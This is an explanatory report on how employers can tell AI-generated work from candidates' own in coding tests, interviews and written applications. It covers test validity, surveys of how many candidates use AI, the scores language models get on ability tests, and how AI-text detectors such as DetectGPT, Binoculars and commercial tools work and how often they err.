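# Telling AI-generated work from human work in hiring tests and interviews

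## Hiring assessments and the question of who did the work

Companies that hire software engineers usually use programming tests, written questions, small projects and several interviews to estimate how well an applicant would do the job. Large language models ("models" for short), the AI systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, generate text or code from a prompt and can now produce most of what such tests ask for. An employer may therefore not know whether the applicant or a model wrote a good answer.

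Some firms respond by running submissions through a detector, a program that estimates how likely it is that a model produced the work. Others supervise candidates more closely or change the test. Whether any of these responses makes sense depends on what the test was meant to measure.

### What each stage shows an employer

The process usually begins with a written application, which includes a résumé, often a cover letter, and sometimes short answers about past work. The employer infers from these that the applicant has the experience the job requires, and perhaps that they write clearly and want this job in particular. That inference was unreliable long before ChatGPT. *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines* (Brown and Vaishampayan, 2025) cites a figure from the job site Indeed that about 40% of candidates lie on their résumés. It also points out that software that screens résumés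 by keyword can reject a good programmer for not listing a language they could have learned quickly.

Applicants who get through often sit a timed online coding test. Goldman Sachs, for example, tells applicants that the programming part takes about 120 minutes. The candidate writes a program to solve a problem, such as finding the first character in a string that does not repeat (the "w" in "swiss"). The testing platform runs the program on a set of inputs, called test cases, and compares the outputs with the right answers. The platform HackerRank recommends 8 to 15 test cases per question in its *Test Cases in Coding and Approximate Solution Questions*. Two or three are samples that candidates can see and use for debugging. The rest are hidden and cover awkward inputs, such as an empty string or a very long one, so a program that handles only the samples will fail them. Each case can carry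 its own points, and the score is the total for the cases the program passes. A program that runs out of time on a case gets no points for it. The visible samples may be worth no points, and on another platform they never count, according to HackerEarth's *Evaluating programming questions*.

The employer infers from that score that the candidate can turn a problem statement into correct and reasonably fast code. But the platform has measured only the program, which would get the same score no matter who wrote it.

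A take-home test is a task that candidates do in their own time and surroundings, usually without supervision. Salesforce sets a timed version. Candidates may download the project to work on their own computers and can add notes on their assumptions, but they must upload everything before time runs out. Assessors judge the result as if it were a real application for deployment. The employer infers from the finished code how the candidate works on an ordinary day with ordinary tools. Brown and Vaishampayan think this is closer to real work than a whiteboard puzzle, though they found little research on whether it is a better way to hire. A take-home test also shows the employer almost nothing about how the code was produced.

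In a live technical interview, the candidate solves a problem in front of an interviewer and explains their thinking aloud. The employer sees the false starts and the replies to follow-up questions as well as the answer, and infers something about the candidate's reasoning and communication. Nerves also affect what the employer sees, and Brown and Vaishampayan cite research in which anxiety significantly lowered candidates' performance.

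In a recorded, or "asynchronous", interview, applicants submit answers through an online platform with no interviewer present, so the employer receives finished answers and cannot interrupt. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) describe these interviews in *A Brave New World of Hiring* and report that employers now widely use AI to assess the answers.

An AI interviewer is software that asks the questions with no human present and often scores the answers as well. In the field experiment reported in Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), though, AI voice agents only asked the questions, and human recruiters judged the answers. According to an earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer, or a choice between the two. Applicants interviewed by the software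 were 12% more likely to get a job offer. Jabarian and Henkel link this to interviews that were more consistently structured and brought out more information relevant to hiring.

It is hard to say how long the hiring process takes. In *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, Romaniuk (2026) surveyed 911 people through Reddit and LinkedIn, whose estimates for 2023–2026 averaged about 4.6 rounds and 5.5 hours of live interviewing. These are impressions from a self-selected group. All 911 also gave identical answers to four separate questions about how relevant interviews were in each period, which is odd enough to lower confidence in the data.

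### Signal and validity

Recruiters call anything they observe that helps them distinguish strong candidates from weak ones a *signal*. A cover letter stops being a signal if strong and weak candidates submit equally polished ones. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How GenAI is reshaping tech hiring*, which had 49 tech professionals as contributors, reported that hiring managers were already complaining of lost signal about two years after ChatGPT appeared. One engineering manager said that the firm's coding problem was so easy to put into a prompt that nobody could be sure whether a submission came from the candidate, a model or both.

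In testing, *validity* is how far a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, such as a prediction of later job performance. The standard reference, the American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014 edition), ties validity to a particular interpretation and use of a score, so it makes no sense to call a test valid without specifying both. A coding score might be excellent evidence that a candidate can get a program to pass hidden test cases with whatever help is available, but poor evidence that they could find a fault in a large system they did not write.

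A hiring test's scores can depend on something that does not matter, or the test can miss part of what does, and AI models can cause either problem. When some candidates use a model and others do not, that choice accounts for part of the difference between their scores. If the employer bans models from the test but the whole team uses them on the job, the test leaves out part of the work.

Poor validity leads employers to hire people who cannot do the job and to reject people who could. Brown and Vaishampayan call these mistakes false positives and false negatives, which can be confusing because in detection a false positive is honest work that a detector flags.

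### Authorship, rules and skill

An employer who doubts a submission may want to know whether a model produced it, whether the candidate broke the rules, or whether the candidate has the skill. People easily confuse these questions, but each needs its own evidence.

Who wrote a text is a matter of fact, even when nobody can find out. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) distinguish a text's origin, meaning which words came from whom, from the standard for judging whether that origin is acceptable. They had 99 people write in an editor that logged every edit and every request to a model, so that they could label each word as human, AI or mixed. Even with that record, they had to choose a cut-off to call a whole document "AI". A text that took 40% of its words from a model counts as AI at a cut-off of 10% but as human at 50%.

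For *Four Years of GenAI*, Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 hiring professionals. Half let candidates use AI in technical interviews, and a third said their organisation had an official policy on evaluating candidates in light of these tools. The sample is small and came largely through the researchers' own contacts, but it is enough to show that rules differ between employers.

A detector built to identify who wrote a text can do badly at enforcing a rule about how AI may be used. In tests by Dycke and colleagues, the commercial detector GPTZero wrongly flagged 18% of human sentences when the task was to pick out AI-written ones. Under a policy that allows a model only to polish language, it wrongly flagged 54% of the permissible sentences. Pangram, another commercial detector, saw its error rate rise from 34% to 60%. The products are hardly at fault, since the text does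 not include what the writer asked the model to do.

Employers want to know whether a candidate is skilled, and neither authorship nor rule-breaking settles that. A candidate who copies a friend's program has broken the rules and shown no skill, yet a perfect detector would correctly label the code human. An excellent engineer might use a model to save an evening's work. Romaniuk notes that in a remote interview a correct response may no longer establish who did the reasoning behind it. The employer then has less evidence about the candidate's skill, but that doesn't mean the candidate lacks it.

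### Four candidates

Models contribute to work in different degrees. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, use four levels for prose:

- human;
- low involvement, where the model corrects typos and grammar;
- high involvement, where it reorganises a human draft;
- fully AI, where the person supplies little more than a topic.

For code, researchers often speak of "hybrid" work, which *AICD Bench* (2026) defines as human code that a model has rewritten or completed. The broader term *AI-involved work* covers any work in which a model generated or substantially changed some part, such as a draft it reorganised, but not work in which it only corrected a comma.

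Some candidates use an editor that completes lines of code as they type. The result fits the definition of hybrid code in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in a code-detection competition, as code that a model partly wrote or completed. Whether the candidate broke a rule depends on whether the rule covers features built into the editor, which a ban on chatbots alone leaves unclear. The candidate probably still chose the approach and rejected bad suggestions, so the code remains decent evidence of skill, unless an accepted suggestion was the one difficult line in the problem. *MultiAIGCD* (Demirok, Kutlu and Mergen, 2025) includes code in which a model repairs a human program that crashes or gives wrong output. This kind of help is more worrying because the model may supply exactly the part that the candidate could not.

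A non-native speaker who writes their own answer and asks a model to fix the grammar has still supplied the content. Their English may matter little if the job is programming, but it matters a great deal if the job is technical writing. Detectors can handle such work badly. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested one called RoBERTa-large, which flagged 48% of human texts after minor polishing by a model and 52% after major polishing, so a flag was almost no guide to how much the model had changed. *MixDetect* (2026) argues more generally that detectors built to sort human text from AI text cannot measure degrees of editing.

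A third candidate submits a model's solution and can fully explain why it works, where it would fail, and what they would change. This breaks no rule if the employer allows models. The explanation is good evidence that the candidate can read and check code, but weaker evidence that they could have written it alone. How much that matters depends on the job. Among the 56 computing educators in the survey by Mahmoud and colleagues, 71% would accept AI-written code from students who fully understand it, though employers are judging future work rather than learning.

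The last candidate pastes in the same solution without understanding it. The file is identical to the third candidate's, so it passes the same hidden tests and gets the same result from any detector that examines only the code. If the employer allows models, this candidate may not have broken a rule either. But the submission is no evidence that they can program, and the employer will discover this only by asking them to do more, such as explain or modify the code.

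Only 27% of the hiring professionals in the same survey were very or extremely confident that their interviews separate genuine skill from AI-assisted work. One hiring professional said of suspect material that "we have a hunch they're generated, but of course it's hard to prove".

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Detectors address only authorship, and they sometimes mislabel human work as AI and AI work as human. Suppose an employer tests two detectors on 200 submissions of known origin, 100 by people and 100 by models, and compares them with a useless program that labels everything "AI".

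| | Model submissions flagged (of 100) | Human submissions flagged (of 100) | Correct answers (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 80 | 5 | 175 (87.5%) |
| Detector B | 90 | 15 | 175 (87.5%) |
| Always answers "AI" | 100 | 100 | 100 (50%) |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of model-produced work that a detector flags, 80% for detector A and 90% for detector B. The *false-positive rate* is the share of human work that it wrongly flags, 5% for A and 15% for B. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct, and A and B are equally accurate. But an employer who rejected everyone flagged would turn away three times as many honest candidates with B as with A.

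The bottom row shows another problem with accuracy. A program that labels everything AI without looking at it still scores 50%, because half the pile is AI. On a pile that was 90% AI, it would score 90%. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) reports a similar result for a system trained to identify whether a person or one of ten families of models had written a piece of code. One version reached 88.4% accuracy on data that was 88.4% human. The paper also reports F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the true-positive rate with the share of flagged items that deserved the flag. Averaged over the eleven possible answers, F1 was 0.086, compared with about 0.085 for a program that answered "human" every time.

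F1 can also make a poor detector look good. On the texts that Dycke and colleagues collected, always answering "AI" gives an F1 of 0.743, and six of the ten detectors they tested scored exactly that. The false-positive rate reveals the problem, because five of the six flagged every text that counted as human and the other flagged 98.6% of them. How much weight a flag on one candidate deserves also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all submissions that models produced.

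Most detectors give a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags a submission. A and B in the table could be the same detector with a stricter and a looser threshold. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of model-human pairs in which the model's submission has the higher score. The 100 model submissions and 100 human ones make 10,000 pairs, so if the model's submission scores higher in 9,200 of them, the AUROC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that scores every model submission above every human one gets 1.

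One of the five detectors that flagged every human text, which measures how predictable the wording is to a language model, had an AUROC of 0.815 on the same collection. AUROC describes how well a detector ranks work, so an employer who wants to act on a flag needs to know the error rates at the threshold in use.

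## How far models can raise a score, and how many candidates use them

How exposed a hiring test is depends on the score a model gets unaided and the share of candidates who use one. An employer can use the model's score to estimate roughly how much a candidate could gain by copying its answers. Evidence of one quantity is not evidence of the other, though people often treat it that way. A chatbot might do very well on a test where hardly anyone cheats, or half the applicants might paste their questions into a chatbot that does no better than they would have done. An employer can measure a model's score in a day or so. The share of candidates who use one is much harder to measure, and most of the published figures measure something else.

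### Running a model through the test

An employer can find a model's unaided score by giving it the same questions as candidates, in the same format and with the same time limit, and marking the answers as usual. The employer should test both a free model and the best paid one, because many candidates will use whatever is free, while the best model's score shows the most they could gain. Candidates can also question an answer that looks wrong, so a trial that accepts only the model's first answers may understate the risk.

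A model can answer the same question differently each time, so measuring its score takes more than one run. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025) reports on six models that took five tests ten times each. On one of the tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 68%, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 7 percentage points between runs. DeepSeek V3 scored about 85% on the same test every time.

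The employer then ranks the model's average against real applicants' scores. The raw score means little, since 60% on a very hard test may beat almost everyone. Ideally, the applicants' scores date from before models were common, because some later applicants will have used one.

A model may also score higher on questions it saw in training. Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf (2024), in *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests*, point out that OpenAI often used practice papers or retired versions for the exam results it announced with GPT-4, and that the model may have been trained on them. Researchers without access to a live test have little choice but to use such material. Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Professionalism*, for example, used an official practice paper to test six models on the professional dilemmas that help to shortlist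 UK doctors for specialty training. An employer can avoid the problem by testing models on its own unpublished questions.

### Ability tests in 2023

In November 2023, Hickman and his co-authors followed most of this procedure with two commercial, unsupervised tests that employers use to screen graduates. The verbal test has 24 questions, each with a short passage and a statement that the candidate must judge true, false or impossible to tell. The quantitative test has 20 number series, each with one number missing. For example, the number after 3, 4, 8, 10, 13 is 16, because the sequence alternates between the series 3, 8, 13 and 4, 10, 16.

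The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was free at the time, and GPT-4, which cost $20 a month. They phrased the request in six ways, ran every combination of model, phrasing and settings at least twice, and added a third run when the first two differed by four points or more. They compared the average scores with those of 38,896 real applicants on the verbal test and 9,253 on the quantitative test.

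| | Verbal test (of 24) | Applicants' percentile | Number series (of 20) | Applicants' percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.4 | 45th | 3.5 | 5th |
| GPT-4 | 19.5 | 95th | 6.3 | 12th |

A candidate who used GPT-4 for both tests would have beaten nearly everyone on the verbal test and done worse than most people on the other. The phrasing of the prompt mattered a good deal for the weaker model, GPT-3.5, which scored at the 9th percentile on the verbal test when given only the question and at the 54th to 63rd with other phrasings. GPT-4 scored above the 90th percentile on that test with every phrasing the researchers tried.

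Both models are now long out of date, and current ones are far better at mathematics, so no employer should rely on number series being too hard for them. The procedure is still useful, but its results expire quickly, since even two models available to candidates on the same day were 50 percentile points apart on the verbal test. Hickman and colleagues also noted that time limits and slow responses made it awkward to rely on a model for a whole test, and they expected those obstacles to disappear.

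### Situational, personality and coding tests

Models have also done well on tests of judgement about people. In several of the five emotional intelligence tests, test-takers read about a situation and judge what someone probably feels or what response would work best. The six models averaged 81% and the human samples 56%. Every model scored more than one standard deviation above the human average, and two, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, scored more than two above it. If human scores follow a bell curve, one and two standard deviations above average correspond to about the 84th and 98th percentiles. However, the human figures come from the tests' validation samples, and job applicants may try harder.

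Employers can prefer some answers to a personality questionnaire over others, even though the questions have no correct answers. In *You Are Rejected!*, Fu and Shi (2025) gave 12 models a questionnaire for software engineers. The models rated 216 statements, such as "I like to work under pressure", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (very strongly agree). Fu and Shi compared the ratings with a single set of reference answers, which they describe as the company's, and concluded that every model failed.

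That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because no company rejected anyone and the paper does not give a pass mark. Fu and Shi measured the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between each model's ratings and the supposedly ideal reference answers. It was 1.6 points for DeepSeek-R1 and between 2.1 and 2.8 for the other eleven models. Two human volunteers who also filled in the questionnaire had gaps of 1.9 and 2.5. Eight of the twelve models therefore came closer to the reference answers than one of the volunteers did, and DeepSeek-R1 came closer than both.

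Fu and Shi blame the mismatch largely on the models' habit of agreeing with everything, but their prompt may also have contributed, because it told the models to give high ratings to whole classes of statements, including those about challenges, teamwork and learning. They also ran each model only once. Finding out whether a model could get a candidate through this questionnaire would require the scores of real applicants and the employer's cut-off.

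Coding tests are the easiest to check, because the platform can run a model's program on the hidden test cases as it would a candidate's. Employers rarely publish the results, although Anthropic has had to redesign its take-home test as its Claude models caught up with applicants. The best public clue is indirect. CodeSignal's *Prevent and detect cheating in recruiting* reports that average scores rose 7.76% for organisations that do not use proctoring (supervision by a person, camera or software) and 1.78% for those that do. CodeSignal sells proctoring along with its tests, so it benefits from the contrast, and firms that pay for supervision may be hiring for different jobs. Still, a larger rise without proctoring is what one would expect if unsupervised candidates were getting more help from models or friends.

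### Suspicions, flags and admissions

Figures for how common cheating is run from under 3% to 92%, mainly because they count different things.

The latest survey by the Institute of Student Employers, a British body whose members recruit graduates and apprentices, found that 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct in their selection processes, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024 (ISE, 2026). The most common kinds were unauthorised use of AI in interviews and in online assessments. The percentage counts employers, not candidates, and a single suspected case is enough for an employer to be included. If each employer assessed 1,000 candidates and noticed every offender, a cheating rate of only one in 400 would still leave about 92% of employers with at least one case. The survey is good evidence that the worry has spread to nearly every graduate recruiter, but it is almost no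 use for estimating the share of candidates involved.

According to Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026), which relied on a Guardian report of the ISE survey, 66% of respondents had seen at least one graduate misuse AI in an interview, and 47% reported AI use in online assessments. ISE gives 47% as the share of employers who reported "occasional misconduct", so the figure for online assessments may be a mix-up.

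Other surveys of recruiters have the same limitation, that a single case is enough for a recruiter to be counted. Fortune (2025) reported that 65% of US hiring managers surveyed by Greenhouse, which sells recruitment software, said they had caught applicants using AI deceptively, such as by reading from generated scripts or appearing as a deepfake.

The assessment company Clevry surveyed 382 HR and talent professionals in the UK and US. ace.media's *Fears of AI cheating in hiring ‘overblown’, new research finds* reports that 62% believed candidates were using AI to cheat, but only 26% said they had seen evidence of candidates manipulating results. Clevry concludes that the fear is out of proportion. However, Clevry sells assessments, so it has as much reason to reassure people as CodeSignal has to alarm them, and recruiters who have seen no evidence may have no way to detect cheating.

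Vendors' figures are at least based on assessments rather than employers. CodeSignal flagged 35% of its proctored assessments in 2025. BriefGlance's *AI Hiring's Integrity Crisis* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at 16%. These flags cover AI use, plagiarism and people taking the test for someone else. The interview company Fabric flagged 38.5% of candidates in 19,368 AI interviews, according to HR Reporter's *Are your job candidates using AI in video interviews?*.

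A flag rate can differ from the cheating rate because it includes false positives. Suppose CodeSignal's system catches 80% of cheats. If it also flags 10% of honest candidates, a flag rate of 35% means that about 36% of candidates cheated. If it flags 30% of honest candidates, the same flag rate means that only 10% cheated. CodeSignal does not give either error rate alongside its figure. A vendor that makes its system more sensitive will also report more flags, even if candidates behave as before.

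HR Reporter cites a poll on Blind, an anonymous app for professionals, in which 20% of 3,617 US respondents said they had secretly used AI in job interviews. Anonymity makes the admissions more believable, but the respondents chose to take part, and the figure counts people who used AI once the same as those who used it in every interview. theHRDIRECTOR's *Hiring managers concerned about use of GenAI to cheat on recruitment assessments* covers a survey by another assessment company, Talogy, in which 22% of job seekers reported using generative AI when completing assessments. The sample included only 138 job seekers, so this is about 30 people.

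### What applicants say, and what a warning does

*Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments* (Robie, Wingate and colleagues, 2026) has the best data of this kind because it surveyed large samples of real applicants about one particular assessment, which had both cognitive and non-cognitive parts. In the third quarter of 2024, fewer than 3% of 5,675 applicants reported using generative AI, though up to 19% reported using it in combination with resources such as search engines. A survey of another 3,356 applicants a year later found that use had risen. Robie's post to fellow academics, *The "Synthetic Talent" Surge* (2026), put the increase at "3% to over 23.3%" in twelve months.

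The true rise may be much smaller. The 3% leaves out people who combined AI with a search engine, and if the 2025 question counted some of them, the rise could be closer to one from 19% to 23%. Search engines have also begun to put AI-written answers above their results, which makes it harder to separate using AI from using a search engine. Either way, about a fifth of these applicants admitted to some help of this kind by 2025.

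The researchers also randomised what applicants read before they started. In 2024 they tried three warnings: that AI was prohibited and answers might be reviewed, that using it was unfair to others, and that honest answers would lead to a better job match. All three reduced reported use. There was limited evidence that the first worked best, so they tested only that one in 2025. Robie reports that 10.6% of applicants who saw it admitted using AI, less than half the 23.3%. Applicants did not seem to resent the warning. HR Reporter's *What’s an effective way to curb genAI use by job candidates?* quotes its full wording, which calls outside help "strictly prohibited" and says it "may lead to further review of your answers".

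Candidates who have just read the warning have an obvious reason to keep quiet about using ChatGPT. Because the experiment assigned candidates at random, the drop in admissions can safely be credited to the warning, but an unknown part of it could reflect less candour rather than less use. theHRDIRECTOR reports a similar drop in Talogy's figures. Among more than 2,000 participants, the share using any outside help, including friends and family, fell from 28% to 13% when candidates first signed an "honesty contract". If Talogy also relied on self-reports, the same doubt applies. An employer can reasonably use a warning anyway, since it costs almost nothing, but should not treat 10.6% as the remaining rate of AI use.

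Robie and colleagues found that applicants who used AI did not systematically get higher or lower scores for potential fit with the job. AI may still have helped them, because the comparison is between different people. If weaker candidates were more likely to use a model, and it raised their scores to the average, users and non-users would end up with similar scores even though every user had gained. HR Reporter says applicants mostly gave demanding questions or confusing instructions as their reasons for using AI, which hints at this explanation.

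### Scores before and after ChatGPT

Researchers can also look for model use in test scores instead of relying on what people say. If many candidates were getting useful help, average scores on unsupervised tests should have risen after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Testing After ChatGPT* (Dabdoub and Pool, 2026) examined archived applicant scores on two cognitive tests and one personality test. The changes were statistically significant but negligible in size and inconsistent in direction. Dabdoub and Pool concluded that the scores gave no meaningful support to the idea that cheating with models is widespread. Talogy likewise reports no notable change in average scores on its high-volume tests.

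Deeper Signals, an assessment company, describes the archive as covering more than a million applicants over the 27 months before and after ChatGPT's release. With that many people, a substantial rise in the average score would have been easy to detect. Dabdoub and Pool also checked whether scores had changed differently with age, because younger people use these tools more. According to Deeper Signals, younger applicants showed no meaningful gains either. This check is useful because many other changes over those years, such as those in the economy, would have affected all ages.

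But the archive ends in February 2025, 27 months after November 2022. That is about half a year before the applicants in the second survey by Robie and colleagues reported much more use, and the archive includes the period in 2024 when fewer than 3% admitted to using generative AI alone. The two studies are compatible, because scores may have stayed flat while few people were using models. The archive has no data on what has happened since.

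The format of the tests probably helped too. Deeper Signals says that Dabdoub and Pool credit the time limit on their cognitive test and the display of personality items one at a time, both of which make it harder to copy questions into another program. A coding test gives the candidate a couple of hours and one long problem to paste, so Dabdoub and Pool's result doesn't conflict with the jump in unproctored scores that CodeSignal reports.

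The pool of applicants may also have changed. Fortune describes people using AI to send huge numbers of applications, sometimes without knowing what the company does. If that brought in weaker candidates, it would have lowered the average score and could have hidden some gains from cheating. Averages alone can't show whether this happened.

### Why a stable average can mislead

Employers hire from the top of the list, and a small group of applicants can take many of the top places without changing the average score much.

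Suppose 1,000 candidates take a test, and their unaided scores would follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A random 100 of them use a model, and each gains one standard deviation. The mean rises by only 0.1. The employer invites the top 100. If nobody had used a model, that would have been everyone above 1.28, including about 10 of the users. With the inflated scores, the cut-off rises to 1.44. A user can clear it with an unaided score of 0.44, and 33 of the 100 do. The other 900 candidates still need 1.44, and 67 of them get through. Users therefore make up a third of the shortlist, despite being a tenth of the candidates, and 23 candidates who didn't use a model lose their places.

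The same calculation gives the results below for other levels of use. The first and last rows use the 2024 and 2025 headline shares from Robie's post.

| Candidates who gain one standard deviation | Rise in the mean | Their share of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03 | 11% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 33% |
| 23% | 0.23 | 61% |

The more selective the employer, the larger the share of model users among the candidates it takes. If 10% of the 1,000 candidates use a model and the employer takes only the top 10, more than half of those 10 will be users. British graduate recruiters now receive 141 applications per role, according to ISE.

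A result described as negligible could still include a rise of 0.1. With a million records, such a rise would certainly be statistically significant, but researchers conventionally call even 0.2 a small effect, and a shift of 0.1 between two equally large groups explains only about 0.25% of the variation in scores. Dabdoub and Pool found changes in both directions, which is evidence against a steady gain of that size across all three tests but does not rule out one on a single test.

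The gain of one standard deviation is an assumption, and on some tests it will be far too high. On the 2023 verbal test, it would have been too low for an average applicant who copied from GPT-4, which scored about 1.6 standard deviations above the applicants' mean. GPT-3.5 scored at the 45th percentile on that test, so copying from it would have raised weak candidates' scores and lowered those of strong candidates. The average would barely have changed, but the employer would have learned nothing about those candidates from the copied scores.

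The shape of the score distribution is more informative than its average. Hickman and colleagues advise test developers to watch for a second peak around the score that a popular model gets. Developers can also count how many candidates pass a cut-off fixed before models were common. In the example with 100 users, about 13% of candidates would clear the old top-tenth mark of 1.28. A company with tens of thousands of results would easily see that increase. An employer with 200 applicants would expect 26 above the mark instead of 20, but chance alone produces 26 or more about one time in ten.

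## Detecting model-written applications and essays

An employer can sometimes tell from test scores that some applicants used a model, but not which ones. Cover letters and written answers have no scores to study, and the employer usually wants to know whether a model wrote one particular text. Software detectors try to determine this in one of two ways. A zero-shot detector uses word probabilities from an existing language model and needs no labelled examples. A trained detector learns from texts already labelled as human or machine-written.

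### Zero-shot detectors

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It can do the same for text it did not write, so a detector can run a candidate's answer through the model and record how probable each token was, given the tokens before it.

Suppose each word in the sentence "I enjoy solving problems" is one token, and the model allows only three words at each position, one with a probability of 1/2 and two with 1/4 each. The writer used the most likely word everywhere except at "enjoy".

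| Word | Probability | Logarithm (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1/2 | −1 |
| enjoy | 1/4 | −2 |
| solving | 1/2 | −1 |
| problems | 1/2 | −1 |
| Whole sentence | 1/32 | −5 |

The total, −5, is the sentence's *log-likelihood*. Dividing by the number of tokens and dropping the minus sign gives the log-perplexity, 1.25. The *perplexity* is 2 to that power, about 2.4, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model was choosing between at each step. (Researchers mostly use natural logarithms, which would not change the perplexity or any of the final scores below.)

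Models favour probable words, so low perplexity hints that a model wrote the text. But perplexity alone is a poor guide because it also depends on the topic. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and the result had a higher perplexity than typical human writing because those words rarely occur together. Cover letters probably have the opposite problem, since "I am writing to apply for the position of" is predictable whoever writes it.

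DetectGPT, which Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, introduced, gets around this by comparing a passage with slightly reworded versions of itself. The idea is that a model's own output sits near a local peak of probability, so almost any rewording makes it less probable. Rewording a human passage can move its probability either way. For a passage x and rewordings x̃, the method calculates

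d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

A second model produces the rewordings, typically 100, by blanking out about 15% of the words and filling the gaps. Suppose three rewordings of the example, such as "I enjoy solving puzzles", have log-likelihoods of −6, −7 and −8. Their average is −7, so d is 2. DetectGPT divides d by the standard deviation of the rewordings' log-likelihoods, here 1, and flags the passage if the result exceeds a threshold. Mitchell and colleagues call the measure *probability curvature* because it approximates how sharply the log-probability falls around the passage. DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.95 on fake news articles written by a 20-billion-parameter model, against 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method.

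Scoring 100 rewordings is slow. The faster successor in Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, leaves the passage alone and compares each word with the words that the model could have put in its place:

curvature = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihood when every word is drawn at random from the model's probabilities, with the preceding text held fixed. In the example, the log-probability of a random draw has a mean of −1.5 and a variance of 0.25 at each position. Over four words, μ is −6 and σ is 1, so the curvature is (−5 + 6) / 1 = 1. Bao and colleagues found that curvatures clustered around 0 for human news articles and around 3 for machine-written ones. Their method ran 340 times faster than DetectGPT and caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a false-positive rate of 1%.

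Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, uses two similar models, P and Q, and takes a ratio:

B = [−(1/L) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ)] / [−(1/L) Σᵢ Σ_w Q(w) log P(w)]

L is the number of tokens, i runs over positions in the text and w over the vocabulary. The numerator is the text's log-perplexity under P. The denominator, the log of the *cross-perplexity*, measures how improbable Q's predictions are under P at the same positions. Suppose Q gives 1/4 to the word to which P gives 1/2, and gives 1/2 and 1/4 to the two words to which P gives 1/4 each. The denominator is then ¼ × 1 + ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.75, and B is 1.25 / 1.75, or about 0.71. Binoculars classifies text scoring below 0.901 as machine-written, so it would flag the sentence. A strange topic raises the numerator and denominator together, which is why the capybara passage scored 0.73 and was classified correctly.

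Hans and colleagues reported that the detector Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but it has done worse on harder material. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and two other free detectors each missed more than two-thirds of every version's rewrites, and were only modestly better than chance at ranking rewrites above originals. Rewrites are harder to catch than text a model wrote from scratch because they keep the human author's content. Many applicants use models to rewrite their own drafts, so an employer should not rely on a free zero-shot detector to catch them.

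### Trained detectors

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, using a typical procedure. The training data consisted of 3,164 pairs, each containing an original abstract and a model's rewrite of it, so that the detector could not rely on topic to tell them apart. The classifier was RoBERTa-base, an older language model with 125 million parameters. It processed up to 512 tokens of each text and scored how likely the text was to be a rewrite. To choose the threshold, the researchers ran the trained detector on human abstracts it had never processed and set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of them.

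Commercial companies do this on a larger scale. Pangram says it trains its classifier on the output of many models and prompts, looks for remaining errors, generates AI texts similar to the human texts it misclassified, and retrains until the errors disappear. It also adds text from new models as they come out. Originality.ai sells a trained classifier too, whereas GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies across a text, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

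### How well commercial detectors do

The test in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is the most relevant to employers because it includes résumés. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 in six genres and had four models each write a counterpart to every passage. For each commercial detector, the table gives the share of human passages it wrongly flagged, then the share of AI passages it missed from the model whose writing it missed most often.

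| Text (average human length) | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés (790 words) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% |
| Blogs (199 words) | 0% / 1% | 0.5% / 4.5% | 0% / 2.1% |
| Amazon reviews (80 words) | 0.5% / 0.5% | 2.4% / 5% | 1.7% / 1.6% |
| Amazon reviews under 50 words | 1.9% / 1.5% | 3.0% / 13.4% | not scored |

A free detector based on RoBERTa wrongly flagged 69% of the human résumés.

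The commercial detectors' results for résumés look perfect, but the test included only 192 human résumés. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human résumés would still make no mistakes on 192 of them about one time in 18. Jabarian and Imas also picked the thresholds for the full-length genres after the fact, using whatever value best separated human from AI passages in each genre, while an employer has to choose a threshold without knowing which applications are AI-written. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels.

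The paper also reports results with the threshold fixed at 0.5 throughout. At that setting, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of AI passages, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of human passages and missed at most 2.9% of AI passages. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of human passages but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, so its good results depended a lot on tuning the threshold.

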